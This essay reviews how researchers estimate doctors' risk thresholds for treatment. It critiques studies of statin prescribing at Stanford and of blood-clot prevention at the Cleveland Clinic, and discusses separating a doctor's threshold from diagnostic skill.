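Another problem with the lower threshold is that it mostly describes the patients. Logistic regression makes the average predicted probability equal to the overall treatment rate, so the risk at which the curve passes through that rate is a kind of average of the patients' risks. It is close to their geometric mean in the log version and to their ordinary mean, which a few high-risk patients raise, in the straight-line version. That is probably why the threshold moves from 3.6 to 5.9 per cent. Patel and colleagues call the two results similar, but the guidelines'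 5 per cent cut-off lies between them.

Suppose a second clinic has doctors who behave exactly like Stanford's, but half of its patients have a 5 per cent risk and the other half have a 20 per cent risk. Its doctors would treat 37 per cent of patients. The lower threshold would change to about 10 per cent, but the 50 per cent point would still be 23 per cent.

### Agreement with the guidelines

American guidelines used the pooled cohort equations with cut-offs of 5 per cent for "borderline" risk, 7.5 per cent for "intermediate" and 20 per cent for "high". Patel and colleagues conclude that doctors' decisions before 2013 "generally concurred" with the cut-offs an expert panel later chose. The lower threshold is near 5 per cent and the upper one near 20. They also note that 3.6 per cent falls within the range of 3 to 4 per cent suggested by a cost-effectiveness analysis.

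This comparison is a weak test. The two learned thresholds differ more than sixfold, and each could match any of three cut-offs or a cost-effectiveness range, so at least one match was likely whatever the doctors did. The method also did not specify beforehand which threshold should match which cut-off.

A fairer comparison would use the cut-off that corresponds to the 50 per cent point, which is the 7.5 per cent risk at which the 2018 guideline began to firmly recommend treatment. On the rebuilt curve, only about a third of patients at that risk got a statin. The formula for the optimal threshold shows how large the disagreement is. A threshold of 7.5 per cent means that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. At a threshold of 23 per cent, it is a little over 3 times.

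Patel and colleagues also make the narrower claim that doctors tend to agree the benefits outweigh the harms in the high-risk group. The data support this claim better, though at exactly 20 per cent the curve is still just below half.

Data from elsewhere in the United States also suggest that practice fell well short of the later guideline. *Is race or ethnicity associated with under‐utilization of statins among women* used data collected between 2009 and 2011 and included 151 women whose only reason to take a statin was a calculated risk of 7.5 per cent or more. About 20 per cent of them were taking one.

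### What makes a slope

The Stanford curve has no step at 5, 7.5 or 20 per cent because it is a logistic curve, which is always smooth and would not show a sudden change in what doctors did.

British records show a step in statin prescribing at an official threshold. Under guidance in force until 2014, general practitioners were to prescribe a statin at a ten-year risk of 20 per cent on QRISK, a British risk calculator. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* (Scott, Redaniel and colleagues, 2022) examined 31,649 patients with recorded scores between 10 and 30. Doctors prescribed a statin within 60 days to 9.7 per cent of patients with a score of 19 and 18.1 per cent of those with a score of 20, so they were clearly responding to the cut-off. But they treated only 21 per cent of all patients who scored between 20 and 30. A researcher who defined the threshold as the score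 at which doctors treat half their patients would therefore have put it above 30, if anywhere.

Doctors with different thresholds can produce a gradual slope between them. If every Stanford doctor had a sharp threshold and saw a similar mix of patients, the share treated at any risk would simply be the share of doctors whose threshold was lower. The rebuilt curve would then mean that 26 per cent of doctors treat at a risk of 5 per cent or below, 22 per cent have thresholds between 5 and 20, and the rest wait for something higher. This can't be the whole explanation. The curve reaches only 73 per cent for a patient who is certain to have a heart attack or stroke, which would mean that more than a quarter of doctors never prescribe statins for prevention at all. (Hardly any patients have risks that high, so the end of the curve is mostly guesswork.)

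Practices differ, though. In the British data, the practices that Scott and colleagues classed as following the cut-off treated 35 per cent of patients scoring between 20 and 30, while the others treated about 12.5 per cent. Scott and colleagues sorted the practices by how much their prescribing jumped at 20, which exaggerates the gap. Patel and colleagues suggest extending their method to individual physicians, which would show how much of the slope comes from differences between physicians.

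Doctors may also be basing their decisions on cholesterol rather than risk. Finnikin, Willis and colleagues (2021), in *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention*, examined 686,560 cholesterol test results from England and Wales. Doctors had recorded a risk score with about a fifth of them, and in those cases the score was the best predictor of whether the patient got a statin. In the rest, total cholesterol was by far the best predictor, followed by diabetes and then the risk that the researchers calculated afterwards. Doctors may record a score because they are already considering a statin, so recording it may not have changed the decision. But the result matters for Stanford, where doctors before 2013 had a guideline built on cholesterol targets. Cholesterol is an input to the pooled cohort equations, so a doctor who looked only at cholesterol would still seem to have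 a risk threshold, like the doctor who scanned patients with a head injury only if they were confused.

Patients' own wishes also affect whether a statin is prescribed. Brown, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Sex Disparities in Nonacceptance of Statin Therapy*, used software to search more than four million doctors' notes in Massachusetts for patients who had turned down a statin. Of 24,212 patients at high risk, 21.9 per cent declined when a clinician first recommended one. Such refusals usually appear only in the free text of the notes, so in a study of prescriptions they look like doctors' decisions not to treat.

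Patients' refusals can have a large effect on a threshold. Suppose 22 per cent of the Stanford patients would also have refused a statin, whatever their risk. Doctors who recommended one to half of the patients at some level of risk would then treat only 39 per cent of them. The rebuilt curve reaches 39 per cent at a risk of about 12 per cent, so that would be the risk at which doctors recommended statins to half of their patients. The 23 per cent threshold would reflect patients' reluctance as well as doctors' recommendations. The Massachusetts patients already had artery disease, diabetes or very high cholesterol, and healthier people might refuse more often, which would lower the doctors' threshold further.

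In *Reasons for non-acceptance of statin therapy by patients at high cardiovascular risk*, patients' reasons for declining statins included wanting to try diet and exercise first, disliking medicines in general and fearing side effects. Risk calculators use none of these as inputs. The pooled cohort equations also leave out family history of early heart disease, which *Patient Factors Influencing the Prescribing of Lipid Lowering Drugs for Primary Prevention* confirmed as a predictor of statin prescribing in Britain. Two Stanford patients with the same calculated risk could therefore differ in ways that gave their doctor good reason to treat one and not the other.

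Whether to count patients' wishes as part of the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Patel and colleagues want to count them because they are describing the community's standard of care, including costs and shared decisions. But patients' wishes would distort an estimate of what doctors mean by "high risk".

### After the calculator came out

Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23,291 patients whose risk assessments came after 2013, when the calculator and its cut-offs were public. Doctors prescribed a statin to 20.8 per cent of them. The thresholds were 3.9 and 23.7 per cent, compared with 3.6 and 23.0 before.

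Little may have changed because doctors were already treating roughly the people the new guideline was meant for. Doctors may also have mostly ignored the calculator, a possibility Patel and colleagues also raise. The rebuilt curves favour this second explanation. A guideline that recommends treatment at 7.5 per cent ought to raise the treatment rate at that threshold well above a third, but the rate went from about 32 to about 30 per cent. Clough, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Providers' Beliefs of Statins for Primary Prevention*, likewise describe uptake of the 2013 guideline as modest.

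Something similar happened in England in 2014, when the official cut-off fell from 20 to 10 per cent, making about 4.5 million more people eligible. Pate, Emsley and van Staa (2020), in *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*, used a large set of medical records to calculate the risk for each person who started a statin. The average was 20.65 per cent in the year before the change and 20.27 per cent in the year after.

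Among new statin users whose doctors had recorded a risk score, the average score fell from 21.85 to 18.65 per cent. Over the same two years, the share of new users with a recorded score rose from 26 to 43 per cent. Pate and colleagues think the average fell because doctors had started scoring more of their moderate-risk patients, while prescribing much as before. An earlier analysis had used only recorded scores, and the government body that issued the guideline cited it as evidence of the guideline's impact. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem at Stanford by calculating every patient's risk themselves.

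The English average also stayed steady because two changes roughly cancelled out. People with risks between 10 and 20 per cent became a larger share of new users, as the guideline was meant to achieve, while people with risks below 10 per cent became a smaller share. A nearly constant threshold at Stanford could also result from offsetting changes, for instance if some doctors adopted the calculator and began treating more people while others grew more cautious.

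### When the score is wrong for one group

Patel and colleagues suggest estimating thresholds separately for different groups of patients. For example, if doctors wait for a higher risk before treating Black patients than white patients, that may be a sign of unequal care. They also warn that the risk score itself can create such a difference.

Suppose doctors judge risk accurately and treat both men and women at a true risk of 10 per cent. Suppose also that the calculator is right about women but gives a man whose true risk is 10 per cent a score of 15 per cent. The records will show a threshold of 10 per cent for women and 15 per cent for men, and the doctors will seem less willing to treat men. This is plausible because the pooled cohort equations tend to overestimate risk more in men than in women, as Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults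 with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*.

Using one cut-off for everybody has the reverse effect. An alert at a score of 10 would go off for women at a true risk of 10 per cent and for men at about 7 per cent. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best cut-off on a faulty score is the score at which the actual rate of disease equals H/(H + B), the optimal threshold for true risk. In the example, that score is 10 for women and 15 for men, if benefits and harms are the same for both. Treating the two groups equally can therefore require different cut-offs, and Patel and colleagues recommend reporting each group's threshold with a measure of how far the score is from true risk in that group.

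Patel and colleagues didn't report such a measure for Stanford. They checked the equations with the C-statistic, which measures how well a score ranks patients. It was 0.71, similar to its value in the populations the equations came from, and they take this as a reason to think their thresholds can be meaningfully compared with the guideline's. But if the calculator gave every patient double their true risk, the ranking, and therefore the C-statistic, would be unchanged, while both thresholds would be twice as high as they should be.

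A faulty risk score can't explain every difference between groups. In the study of American women, eligible Black women had about half the odds of taking a statin that eligible white women had. Most of the eligible women qualified without using the risk calculator, because they had artery disease, diabetes or very high cholesterol. The first Stanford cohort included only 60 Black patients, too few to help with this question.

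The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* has since replaced the 2018 guideline and changed the calculator to new equations called PREVENT. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, give the new cut-offs as 3, 5 and 10 per cent, with treatment recommended from 5 and reasonable from 3 after a discussion with the patient. Stanford's lower threshold of 3.6 per cent falls inside the new borderline band, but this is a coincidence because the two are on different scales.

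Diao and colleagues applied both calculators to a national survey of 24,199 adults. The median risk was 6.0 per cent with the old equations and 2.5 per cent with PREVENT, although the second figure also covers people in their thirties, whom the old equations leave out. They estimate that changing the calculator while keeping the cut-off at 7.5 per cent would have cut the number of people taking or recommended a statin by 10.4 million, and that lowering the cut-off to 5 per cent would have restored about 7.4 million of them. A threshold learned from records applies only to the risk score the researcher used. It cannot be converted to another score by multiplying by a constant, because some patients move up a risk category under the new equations while others move down. With the original records, a researcher could recalculate the risks and fit the curve again.

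### A reference point and an audit

Patel and colleagues propose the learned thresholds mainly as a reference. A hospital introducing a risk score has to choose the level at which the software alerts a doctor, and it would help to know how that level compares with the one its doctors already use. The researchers don't suggest adopting the learned threshold automatically. Doctors may be behind the evidence, make many diagnostic errors or treat some groups worse than others, and an alert set at their threshold would build those faults into the software.

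Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds*, take a similar position. They cite evidence that doctors estimate risk poorly and don't decide by thresholds, but they still consider thresholds useful for comparing doctors with one another or with a proposed standard.

Patel and colleagues' second use is auditing individual cases. A hospital could look for high-risk patients who may have missed out on a statin by reviewing untreated patients above the 50 per cent point. At a risk of 23 per cent, it would review about half of the patients. This seems a sensible place to look, though some of those reviewed will have refused a statin.

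To find low-risk patients taking a statin needlessly, they suggest looking below the risk at which the curve gives a low probability of treatment, such as 5 per cent. On the rebuilt log curve, that threshold is a ten-year risk of about 0.3 per cent, so the audit would flag almost nobody. The straight-line curve never falls to 5 per cent, because it gives even a patient with no risk a 15 per cent chance of a prescription.

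## What counts as high risk of blood clots in hospital

The statin records show what doctors prescribed but not what they would have called high risk. For blood clots in hospital, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital system, also asked doctors what they considered high risk. They compared the answers with what the doctors prescribed and with a calculation of benefit and harm.

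People who are ill and immobile can develop clots in their deep veins, usually in the legs. A clot that breaks loose and lodges in the lungs can kill. Doctors call both problems venous thromboembolism. Daily injections of heparin, a blood thinner, reduce the risk of clots but increase the risk of bleeding. The main guidelines therefore recommend preventive heparin for medical inpatients (those not in hospital for surgery) only if they are at "high risk" of a clot, but none specifies what probability counts as high.

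Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, estimated that probability in six ways. They used the records of 47,889 adults admitted to ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals between October 2017 and January 2020, and survey answers from 214 of the hospitals' doctors. They calculated each patient's risk of a clot within 14 days with the Cleveland Clinic's risk model. The six thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 per cent.

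### Six ways to get a number

Two of the thresholds come from a model of the costs and health effects of giving or withholding heparin. The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as less. At a clot risk of 1.0 per cent, heparin costs $100,000 for each such year gained, a common limit in American studies for what is worth paying. Ignoring cost, heparin does more good than harm from a risk of 0.3 per cent. This second threshold is optimal in the sense of the formula H/(H + B), with only health effects counted.

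The Youden index, a statistical rule, set the threshold for high risk at 0.9 per cent. It picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of patients with clots whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of clot-free patients it leaves unflagged). Flagging an extra group of patients raises sensitivity by the group's share of all clots and lowers specificity by its share of all clot-free patients. If the risk model is accurate, the gain exceeds the loss only when the group's risk is above average. The rule therefore picks a threshold close to the patients' average risk, and 1.0 per cent of patients in this cohort had a clot. The same rule would give a higher threshold at a hospital with sicker patients, even if heparin worked equally well there.

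Some guidelines suggest the Padua score, which gives points for risk factors and counts four or more as high risk. Of the 4,541 patients with exactly four points, 70 (1.5 per cent) had a clot. Some patients in this group were presumably on heparin, so their risk without it would have been higher.

The remaining two thresholds came from the doctors. Their survey answers gave a threshold of about 5.4 per cent. Their prescribing gave a threshold of 1.25 per cent, the risk at which they had a 50 per cent chance of prescribing.

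Mittman and colleagues then estimated what would happen if doctors followed each threshold. They assumed that heparin prevents 46 per cent of clots and increases major bleeding by 65 per cent, and that doctors would withhold it from anyone at high risk of bleeding.

| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients at high risk | Clots per 1,000 | Major bleeds per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
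| No heparin for anyone | – | 0% | 12.6 | 5.2 | 17.8 |
| Doctors' answers | 5.4% | 3.4% | 12.1 | 5.3 | 17.4 |
| Padua score of four | 1.5% | 19.3% | 10.8 | 5.5 | 16.3 |
| Doctors' behaviour | 1.25% | 26.2% | 10.4 | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30.2% | 10.2 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35.2% | 10.0 | 5.7 | 15.7 |
| Net benefit, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.6 | 15.1 |

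The total number of clots and bleeds falls all the way down the table, so it gives no reason to stop at 1 per cent. The reason to stop there is efficiency, because lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent means treating another 1,035 patients for each event avoided. Whether that is too many depends on how much the injections cost and how unpleasant they are, and the table includes neither.

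The 1.0 per cent figure may also have been applied over the wrong time period. *Patient-centered approach to reducing harm from VTE* (Rothberg, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), the Cleveland group's final report to its government funder, gives the threshold from the cost-effectiveness model as a 90-day risk. It treats a 90-day risk of 0.8 per cent as equivalent to a 14-day risk of 0.25 per cent, because most clots appear after the patient has gone home. By that ratio, 1.0 per cent over 90 days is about 0.3 per cent over 14 days. Mittman and colleagues applied the 1.0 per cent directly to 14-day risks. With the conversion, nearly all of their patients would be at high risk instead of 30 per cent. The ratio comes from an earlier version of the risk model and may have changed, but an error of this kind would matter more than most of the differences in the table.

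### What the doctors said

The survey asked doctors for the threshold in two ways. It asked what probability of a clot during the hospital stay they would consider high risk, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It also asked for the largest number of patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot, and the median answer was 50.

To turn the second answer into a threshold, suppose that treating 50 patients prevents one clot. Heparin then reduces each patient's risk by 1/50, or 2 percentage points. If heparin prevents 46 per cent of clots, the risk without it is 2/0.46, or 4.3 per cent. The paper gives 5.4 per cent, which would be correct if heparin prevented 37 per cent of clots. An earlier version of the study used 37 per cent, so the threshold may not have been recalculated when the assumption changed.

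That version, a 2024 preprint by Mittman, Hu and colleagues titled *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, also compared each doctor's two answers. If treatment is 46 per cent effective, a doctor with a firm threshold of 10 per cent should accept treating about 22 patients to prevent one clot, and a doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent should accept about 217. The thresholds implied by the two questions should therefore rise and fall together. Their medians were close, but their correlation across doctors was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

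The correlation may understate the agreement. One or more doctors answered the second question with 1, which converts into an impossible threshold of over 200 per cent, and a few extreme values can hide a relationship in the rest. Comparing ranks would have been safer. The first question also has a weakness, because doctors answered it on a slider from 0 to 10 per cent, and a doctor with no figure in mind might well leave the slider near the middle. The median answer was exactly the middle of the scale, while all the thresholds from other sources were in the bottom sixth.

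### Why doctors treat below their stated threshold

At a threshold of 5.4 per cent, doctors would treat fewer than 4 per cent of patients, but they treated 61 per cent. At a risk of 1.25 per cent, doctors would have to treat about 174 patients to prevent one clot, more than three times the number that the median doctor said was acceptable.

In the preprint, Mittman and colleagues suggest that some doctors think of high risk as a category that includes any patient with a known risk factor, whatever the probability of a clot. Prescribing at the same hospitals fits this explanation. *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism* (Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among patients the Cleveland model classed as low risk, those with a previous clot had 4.6 times the odds of getting heparin and those with active cancer had 2.3 times the odds, after adjustment for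 other characteristics. Some of the difference is reasonable, because these patients tend to have higher calculated risks than others in the low-risk group.

Doctors may also overestimate the risk. Rothberg and colleagues report that when Italian researchers tested the Padua score on 1,180 patients, clots occurred in 11 per cent of the high-risk group and 0.3 per cent of the low-risk group. A doctor who remembers those figures could sensibly set the threshold for high risk at 5 per cent. The same doctor might give heparin to a Cleveland patient with four Padua points, believing the risk to be 11 per cent when it is nearer 1.5 per cent. The doctor would then have stated the threshold sincerely but misjudged the patient's risk.

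Hospitals also have their own reasons to encourage preventive treatment. Since 2010, an American quality measure has called for it in all but low-risk patients. Gunaratne and colleagues mention fear of being sued if an untreated patient develops a clot.

### A 50 per cent point that doesn't fit the data

Mittman and colleagues derived the revealed threshold of 1.25 per cent from a logistic curve with predicted risk as the only input. They describe it as modestly higher than the cost-effectiveness threshold and use it to support their proposed range. But the figure seems incompatible with their treatment rate.

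Only 26.2 per cent of patients had a risk of 1.25 per cent or more. If the curve rises with risk, everyone else had a predicted chance of treatment below one half. If all the patients above the threshold and just under half of those below it got heparin, the overall treatment rate would be about 63 per cent (26.2 + 36.9). A rate of 61 per cent is therefore barely possible, and would require a curve that stays just under one half up to the threshold and then jumps almost to 100 per cent.

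A logistic curve can't do that. Its log-odds are b × (risk − 1.25), where b is the slope. When b is close to zero, everyone's chance of treatment is about 50 per cent, and so is the overall rate. A larger b raises the chance for the minority of patients whose risk is above 1.25 per cent but lowers it for the majority whose risk is below that. The table shows the result for several slopes, using patients' risks roughly reconstructed from the published percentages, median and mean.

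| Slope b, per percentage point of risk | Share of all patients treated |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 40% |
| Sharp cut-off at 1.25% | 26% |

None of these is near 61 per cent. A poor fit can't explain the gap, because the curve's average has to match the actual treatment rate, as with statins. Using the logarithm of risk doesn't explain it either, because it also gives rates below one half. A curve that fell with risk could produce 61 per cent, but the doctors clearly treated riskier patients more often, since clots occurred in 1.35 per cent of patients who got heparin and 0.56 per cent of those who didn't, even though heparin prevents clots.

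A companion paper on the same hospitals and period, Mittman and Rothberg (2026), *Estimated impact of model‐guided venous thromboembolism prophylaxis versus real‐world practice*, makes 1.25 per cent look even less likely. The treatment rate rose from 50 per cent in the lowest-risk group to 87 per cent in the highest, and doctors treated more than half of the patients with a risk under 1 per cent. The risk at which doctors treat half of patients should therefore be at the bottom of the range, near 0.3 per cent, if the treatment rate gets as low as half at all.

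The discrepancy may arise because the curve covers only some of the patients. For a third of the patients, the doctor had consulted decision support, software that estimates the risk or recommends an action. Doctors treated 43.7 per cent of this group, a rate that a curve crossing one half at 1.25 per cent could produce. But the paper describes the curve as covering the whole sample and doesn't print its coefficients. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 1.25 per cent is poor evidence of what these doctors treat as high risk.

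### A threshold that came partly from the software

The preprint used later patients from the same hospitals, and its revealed threshold was 0.55 per cent. By then the admission software required doctors to run the Cleveland risk calculator before ordering heparin. The calculator labelled anyone with a risk above 0.75 per cent as high risk. Doctors didn't have to follow it, and some found ways to avoid using it.

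Doctors gave heparin to 48 per cent of patients when they used the calculator, compared with 76 per cent when they didn't. In the preprint, Mittman and colleagues note that a rate of 76 per cent suggests a threshold slightly below 0.3 per cent. In the same hospitals and months, the threshold was about 0.55 per cent when doctors used the calculator.

Gunaratne and colleagues followed the calculator for longer, over 131,441 admissions up to March 2023. Doctors ordered heparin for about 95 per cent of patients above the software's 0.75 per cent cut-off, regardless of how far above it they were. Below the cut-off, the share fell as risk fell, but it was still 30 per cent for patients at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. A logistic curve smooths over this levelling-off at the cut-off, and its 50 per cent point falls at a risk that neither the doctors nor the programmers had chosen.

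Some of the difference between 48 and 76 per cent may arise because doctors who avoid the calculator are the ones who give heparin to nearly everyone. Gunaratne and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't prove cause. They point to a similar gap, 47 against 75 per cent, in an earlier randomised trial of the calculator, but doctors in that trial also chose whether to use it, so the comparison has the same weakness. The levelling-off at 0.75 per cent is better evidence of the software's influence, because doctors working from their own judgement probably wouldn't have stopped responding to risk at exactly that point.

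The doctors' behaviour can't independently confirm the Youden index as a method, because it was partly a response to the calculator's line of 0.75 per cent, which itself came from a Youden index calculated for the same risk model. This undermines one of the preprint's main conclusions. Mittman and colleagues found it encouraging that three methods agreed on about 0.5 per cent: the doctors' behaviour at 0.55, the Youden index at 0.52 and the Padua score at 0.52. The Padua figure also depended on using the median predicted risk of patients with four points, whose risks ranged from 0.35 to 6.3 per cent. Their mean risk was 0.76 per cent, and using it instead would have reduced the share of patients at high risk from 31 to 13 per cent.

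This influence also affects the 2026 analysis, because its records overlap with the randomised trial in which Rothberg and colleagues counted a 14-day risk of 0.25 per cent as high. Across the whole period, doctors who didn't consult decision support treated 70.7 per cent of their patients, far more than those who did.

By contrast, the American College of Cardiology's *Universal EHRs Clinical Decision Support for Thromboprophylaxis* (2023) summarises a trial in which a different tool increased the use of preventive treatment and reduced clots. A threshold learned from records made after each tool was introduced would be lower at the hospitals in that trial than at the Cleveland Clinic, even if the doctors had started with identical views. Researchers who want the doctors' own threshold need to know whether each doctor saw a risk score and what cut-off came with it. Otherwise, a hospital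 could introduce a cut-off, learn the same cut-off from its doctors' decisions and treat the result as confirmation.

Doctors also differed widely, which a single threshold does not show. Among doctors with at least 25 low-risk admissions, the share of low-risk patients given heparin ranged from under 2 to 100 per cent, with the middle half of doctors between 32 and 76 per cent. Across hospitals, the share ranged from 21 to 77 per cent.

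### Writing the number down

Mittman and colleagues recommend that guideline panels state what probability of a clot counts as high risk, instead of leaving doctors to decide. They propose a range of 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, from which a hospital could choose a threshold based on its budget and its patients' risks and preferences. Between 19 and 35 per cent of patients would then count as high risk. Doctors who disagreed could at least tell whether they disagreed about the threshold or about the patient.

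The preprint proposed a different range, 0.5 to 1 per cent, which barely overlaps with this one. Much of the change seems to come from the risk model's scale. A risk of 1 per cent or more covered 7 per cent of patients in the preprint and 30 per cent in the 2026 paper, so the same written threshold would have made about four times as many patients eligible. As with the statin calculators, a panel that gives a percentage also has to name the calculator, its version and the period the risk covers.

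*GRADE Guidance* (2025) covers a different sort of threshold, for the size of a treatment's effect. It comes from GRADE, an international group whose methods guideline panels widely use. Panels have often called effects trivial, small, moderate or large without giving a reason, and GRADE asks them to set the boundaries in advance.

Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, explain the calculation. A panel first gives the outcome a disutility, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. An effect stops being trivial when the treatment changes the number of people with the outcome, per 1,000 treated, by

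73 − 61 × disutility.

Similar formulas give the boundaries for moderate and large effects. For a deep vein clot, with a disutility of 0.42, the boundaries are 47, 119 and 224 people per 1,000, so preventing 70 clots per 1,000 is a small benefit. For bleeding in the brain, with a disutility of 0.88, the boundaries are 19, 52 and 100, so causing 70 bleeds per 1,000 is a moderate harm. The coefficients come from *Defining decision thresholds for judgments on health benefits and harms*, a randomised study that used hypothetical scenarios. Panels can also ask experts to set the boundaries, preferably before the experts see the treatment's results.

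In 1,000 patients with a 1 per cent risk, heparin prevents between four and five clots, far fewer than the 47 that these formulas set as the boundary for a trivial benefit. Heparin would prevent 47 only if the patients' risk were about 10 per cent, which is close to the rate in Padua's original high-risk group. Even if every clot were as bad as death, the boundary would be 12 per 1,000, and the risk would have to be 2.6 per cent for heparin to reach it. By this standard, heparin's benefit is trivial for most of the patients who get it, and the doctors who said 5 per cent seem less unreasonable.

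But the increase in major bleeding is trivial by the same standard, at three or four more bleeds per 1,000 patients with average bleeding risk, so comparing the two effects doesn't settle whom to treat. Suzumura and colleagues stress that the thresholds aid a panel's judgement and don't replace it. The thresholds can help a panel explain why it considers a benefit worthwhile, but the panel still has to choose the risk at which treatment starts.

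### Arguments against a single number

Bleeding risk is one reason for the clot risk at which heparin is given to differ between patients. Under the 2026 paper's assumptions, heparin prevents 46 per cent of clots and increases bleeds by 65 per cent. If a clot and a major bleed are equally bad, heparin does more good than harm when the risk of a clot is more than about 1.4 times the risk of a bleed (0.65/0.46). A patient with a 0.2 per cent bleeding risk should then have heparin if their clot risk is above about 0.3 per cent, and a patient with a 0.7 per cent bleeding risk should have it if their clot risk is above about 1.0 per cent.

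Mittman and Rothberg tested a rule that gives heparin to patients with a clot risk of at least 1 per cent, unless their bleeding risk is high and exceeds their clot risk. Under the assumptions most favourable to heparin, the rule treats 28 per cent of patients and results in 14.29 clots and bleeds per 1,000. The doctors treated 62 per cent, and the same calculation gives 14.31 for their decisions. The comparison somewhat favours the rule because it takes the Cleveland models' predictions as the true risks, and so ignores anything the doctors noticed that the models leave out.

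Rothberg and colleagues found that the cost-effectiveness threshold depends heavily on life expectancy, because heparin's harms are immediate while much of its benefit comes from avoiding years of leg and lung problems. For a patient with average risks, heparin stopped being cost-effective above an age of about 76. Clots also become more likely with age, so an older patient can be at higher risk yet gain less from treatment.

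Davis, Goodacre and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis for medical inpatients*, an English study that compared giving heparin to all eligible patients with giving it only to those selected by a risk score. Treating everyone was cheaper and better for health than using a score. Compared with treating nobody, it added about 20 days of full health and saved £28 per patient. The scores did badly because they missed too many clots; a Padua score of four or more identified only 37 per cent of the patients who later had a clot. Davis and colleagues conclude that discussion of the right threshold "becomes obsolete".

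They attribute the difference from the American result partly to clots that cause no symptoms at the time but can damage the veins, which their model includes and the American model leaves out. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because treating everyone was still the best option when they assumed that these clots do no lasting damage. Their patients also had a higher average risk, 3.4 per cent for clots with symptoms. Treating everyone remained best until that average fell to 0.6 per cent.

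The two groups may be closer than they appear, because the English risks cover 90 days, while the Cleveland patients' average of 1.3 per cent covers only 14. By the Cleveland group's earlier conversion, that average would be about 4 per cent over 90 days, well above both the American threshold of 1.0 per cent and the English threshold of 0.6 per cent. Under the American model, heparin would then also be the better choice for the typical inpatient.

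Treating everyone by default would still require a threshold for exceptions. When Davis and colleagues assumed a risk score that missed almost no clots, the best policy was to use it and withhold heparin from the 16 per cent of patients with the lowest scores. A guideline written this way would have to define "very low risk" instead of "high risk". Prescribing records from hospitals that already treat nearly everyone would help little with that definition, because they contain few untreated patients. Davis and colleagues suggest randomised trials of heparin in patients whom doctors have identified as low risk.

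## Telling a doctor's threshold from a doctor's skill

Some Cleveland Clinic doctors gave heparin to fewer than 2 per cent of their low-risk patients, and others gave it to all of them. These doctors may have different thresholds for treatment, but doctors also differ in how well they can tell which patients are in danger. A difference in skill can change a treatment rate as much as a difference in threshold. Researchers can't separate the two using decisions alone, so they have also used either what later happened to the patients or doctors' answers to invented cases.

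### Equal thresholds, unequal treatment rates

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, uses two numbers to describe how a doctor makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. In this framework, the doctor places each injured patient on a line from trivial to grave. Patients with minor injuries cluster around one point, patients with severe injuries cluster around a higher one, and the clusters overlap. The first number is the distance between the clusters, called the doctor's perceptual sensitivity, which is different from the sensitivity of a test. The second number is the criterion, the point on the line above which the doctor acts.

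The criterion is a kind of threshold, but it isn't a probability. The probability of severe injury at a given point on the line depends on how common severe injuries are and how far apart the doctor's two clusters are.

Suppose three doctors each see 1,000 injured patients. In each group, 100 patients have severe injuries and should go to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped to treat such injuries. Each doctor notes only whether a patient looks worrying, and knows how reliable that impression is.

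| Doctor | Severe injuries that look worrying | Minor injuries that look worrying | Risk if worrying | Risk if not | Transfers, threshold 20% | Transfers, threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% | 1% | 180 | 180 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 21% | 4.5% | 340 | 340 |
| C | 60 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 14% | 7% | 0 | 1,000 |

Doctors A and B both use a threshold of 20 per cent, but Doctor B transfers nearly twice as many patients and still misses 30 severe injuries, compared with Doctor A's 10. Inferring thresholds from transfer rates would wrongly suggest that Doctor B has the lower one. Doctor C, whose impressions are little better than guesses, never estimates a patient's risk as high as 20 per cent, and so transfers nobody at that threshold but everybody at a threshold of 5 per cent.

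Lack of skill can therefore raise or lower a doctor's treatment rate. It tends to raise the rate when missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, because the threshold is then low and a doctor who can't rule out the danger has to treat.

### Radiologists and the pneumonias they missed

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found Doctor B's pattern among radiologists reading chest X-rays for pneumonia. They used 4.67 million X-rays taken in US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency rooms between 1999 and 2015. Pneumonia suited the study because a patient whose pneumonia the radiologist misses will eventually have clear symptoms, according to *Missed diagnoses*, an account of the study from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient came back within ten days of a negative reading and turned out to have pneumonia.

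The hospitals assign X-rays to radiologists more or less at random, so every radiologist sees about the same share of patients with pneumonia. This makes it possible to separate skill from preference. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 80 patients and misses 10 cases, while the second diagnoses it in 120 and misses 20. Both saw about the same number of true cases, so the second radiologist caught 10 fewer of them. The second also made 40 more diagnoses, so 50 more of them must have been false. The researcher doesn't need to know how many patients had pneumonia to work this out.

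A lower threshold can't produce that result by itself. A radiologist who became more cautious without becoming less accurate would diagnose more people and miss fewer cases. If the second radiologist had missed only 5 cases, a difference in caution alone could explain the results.

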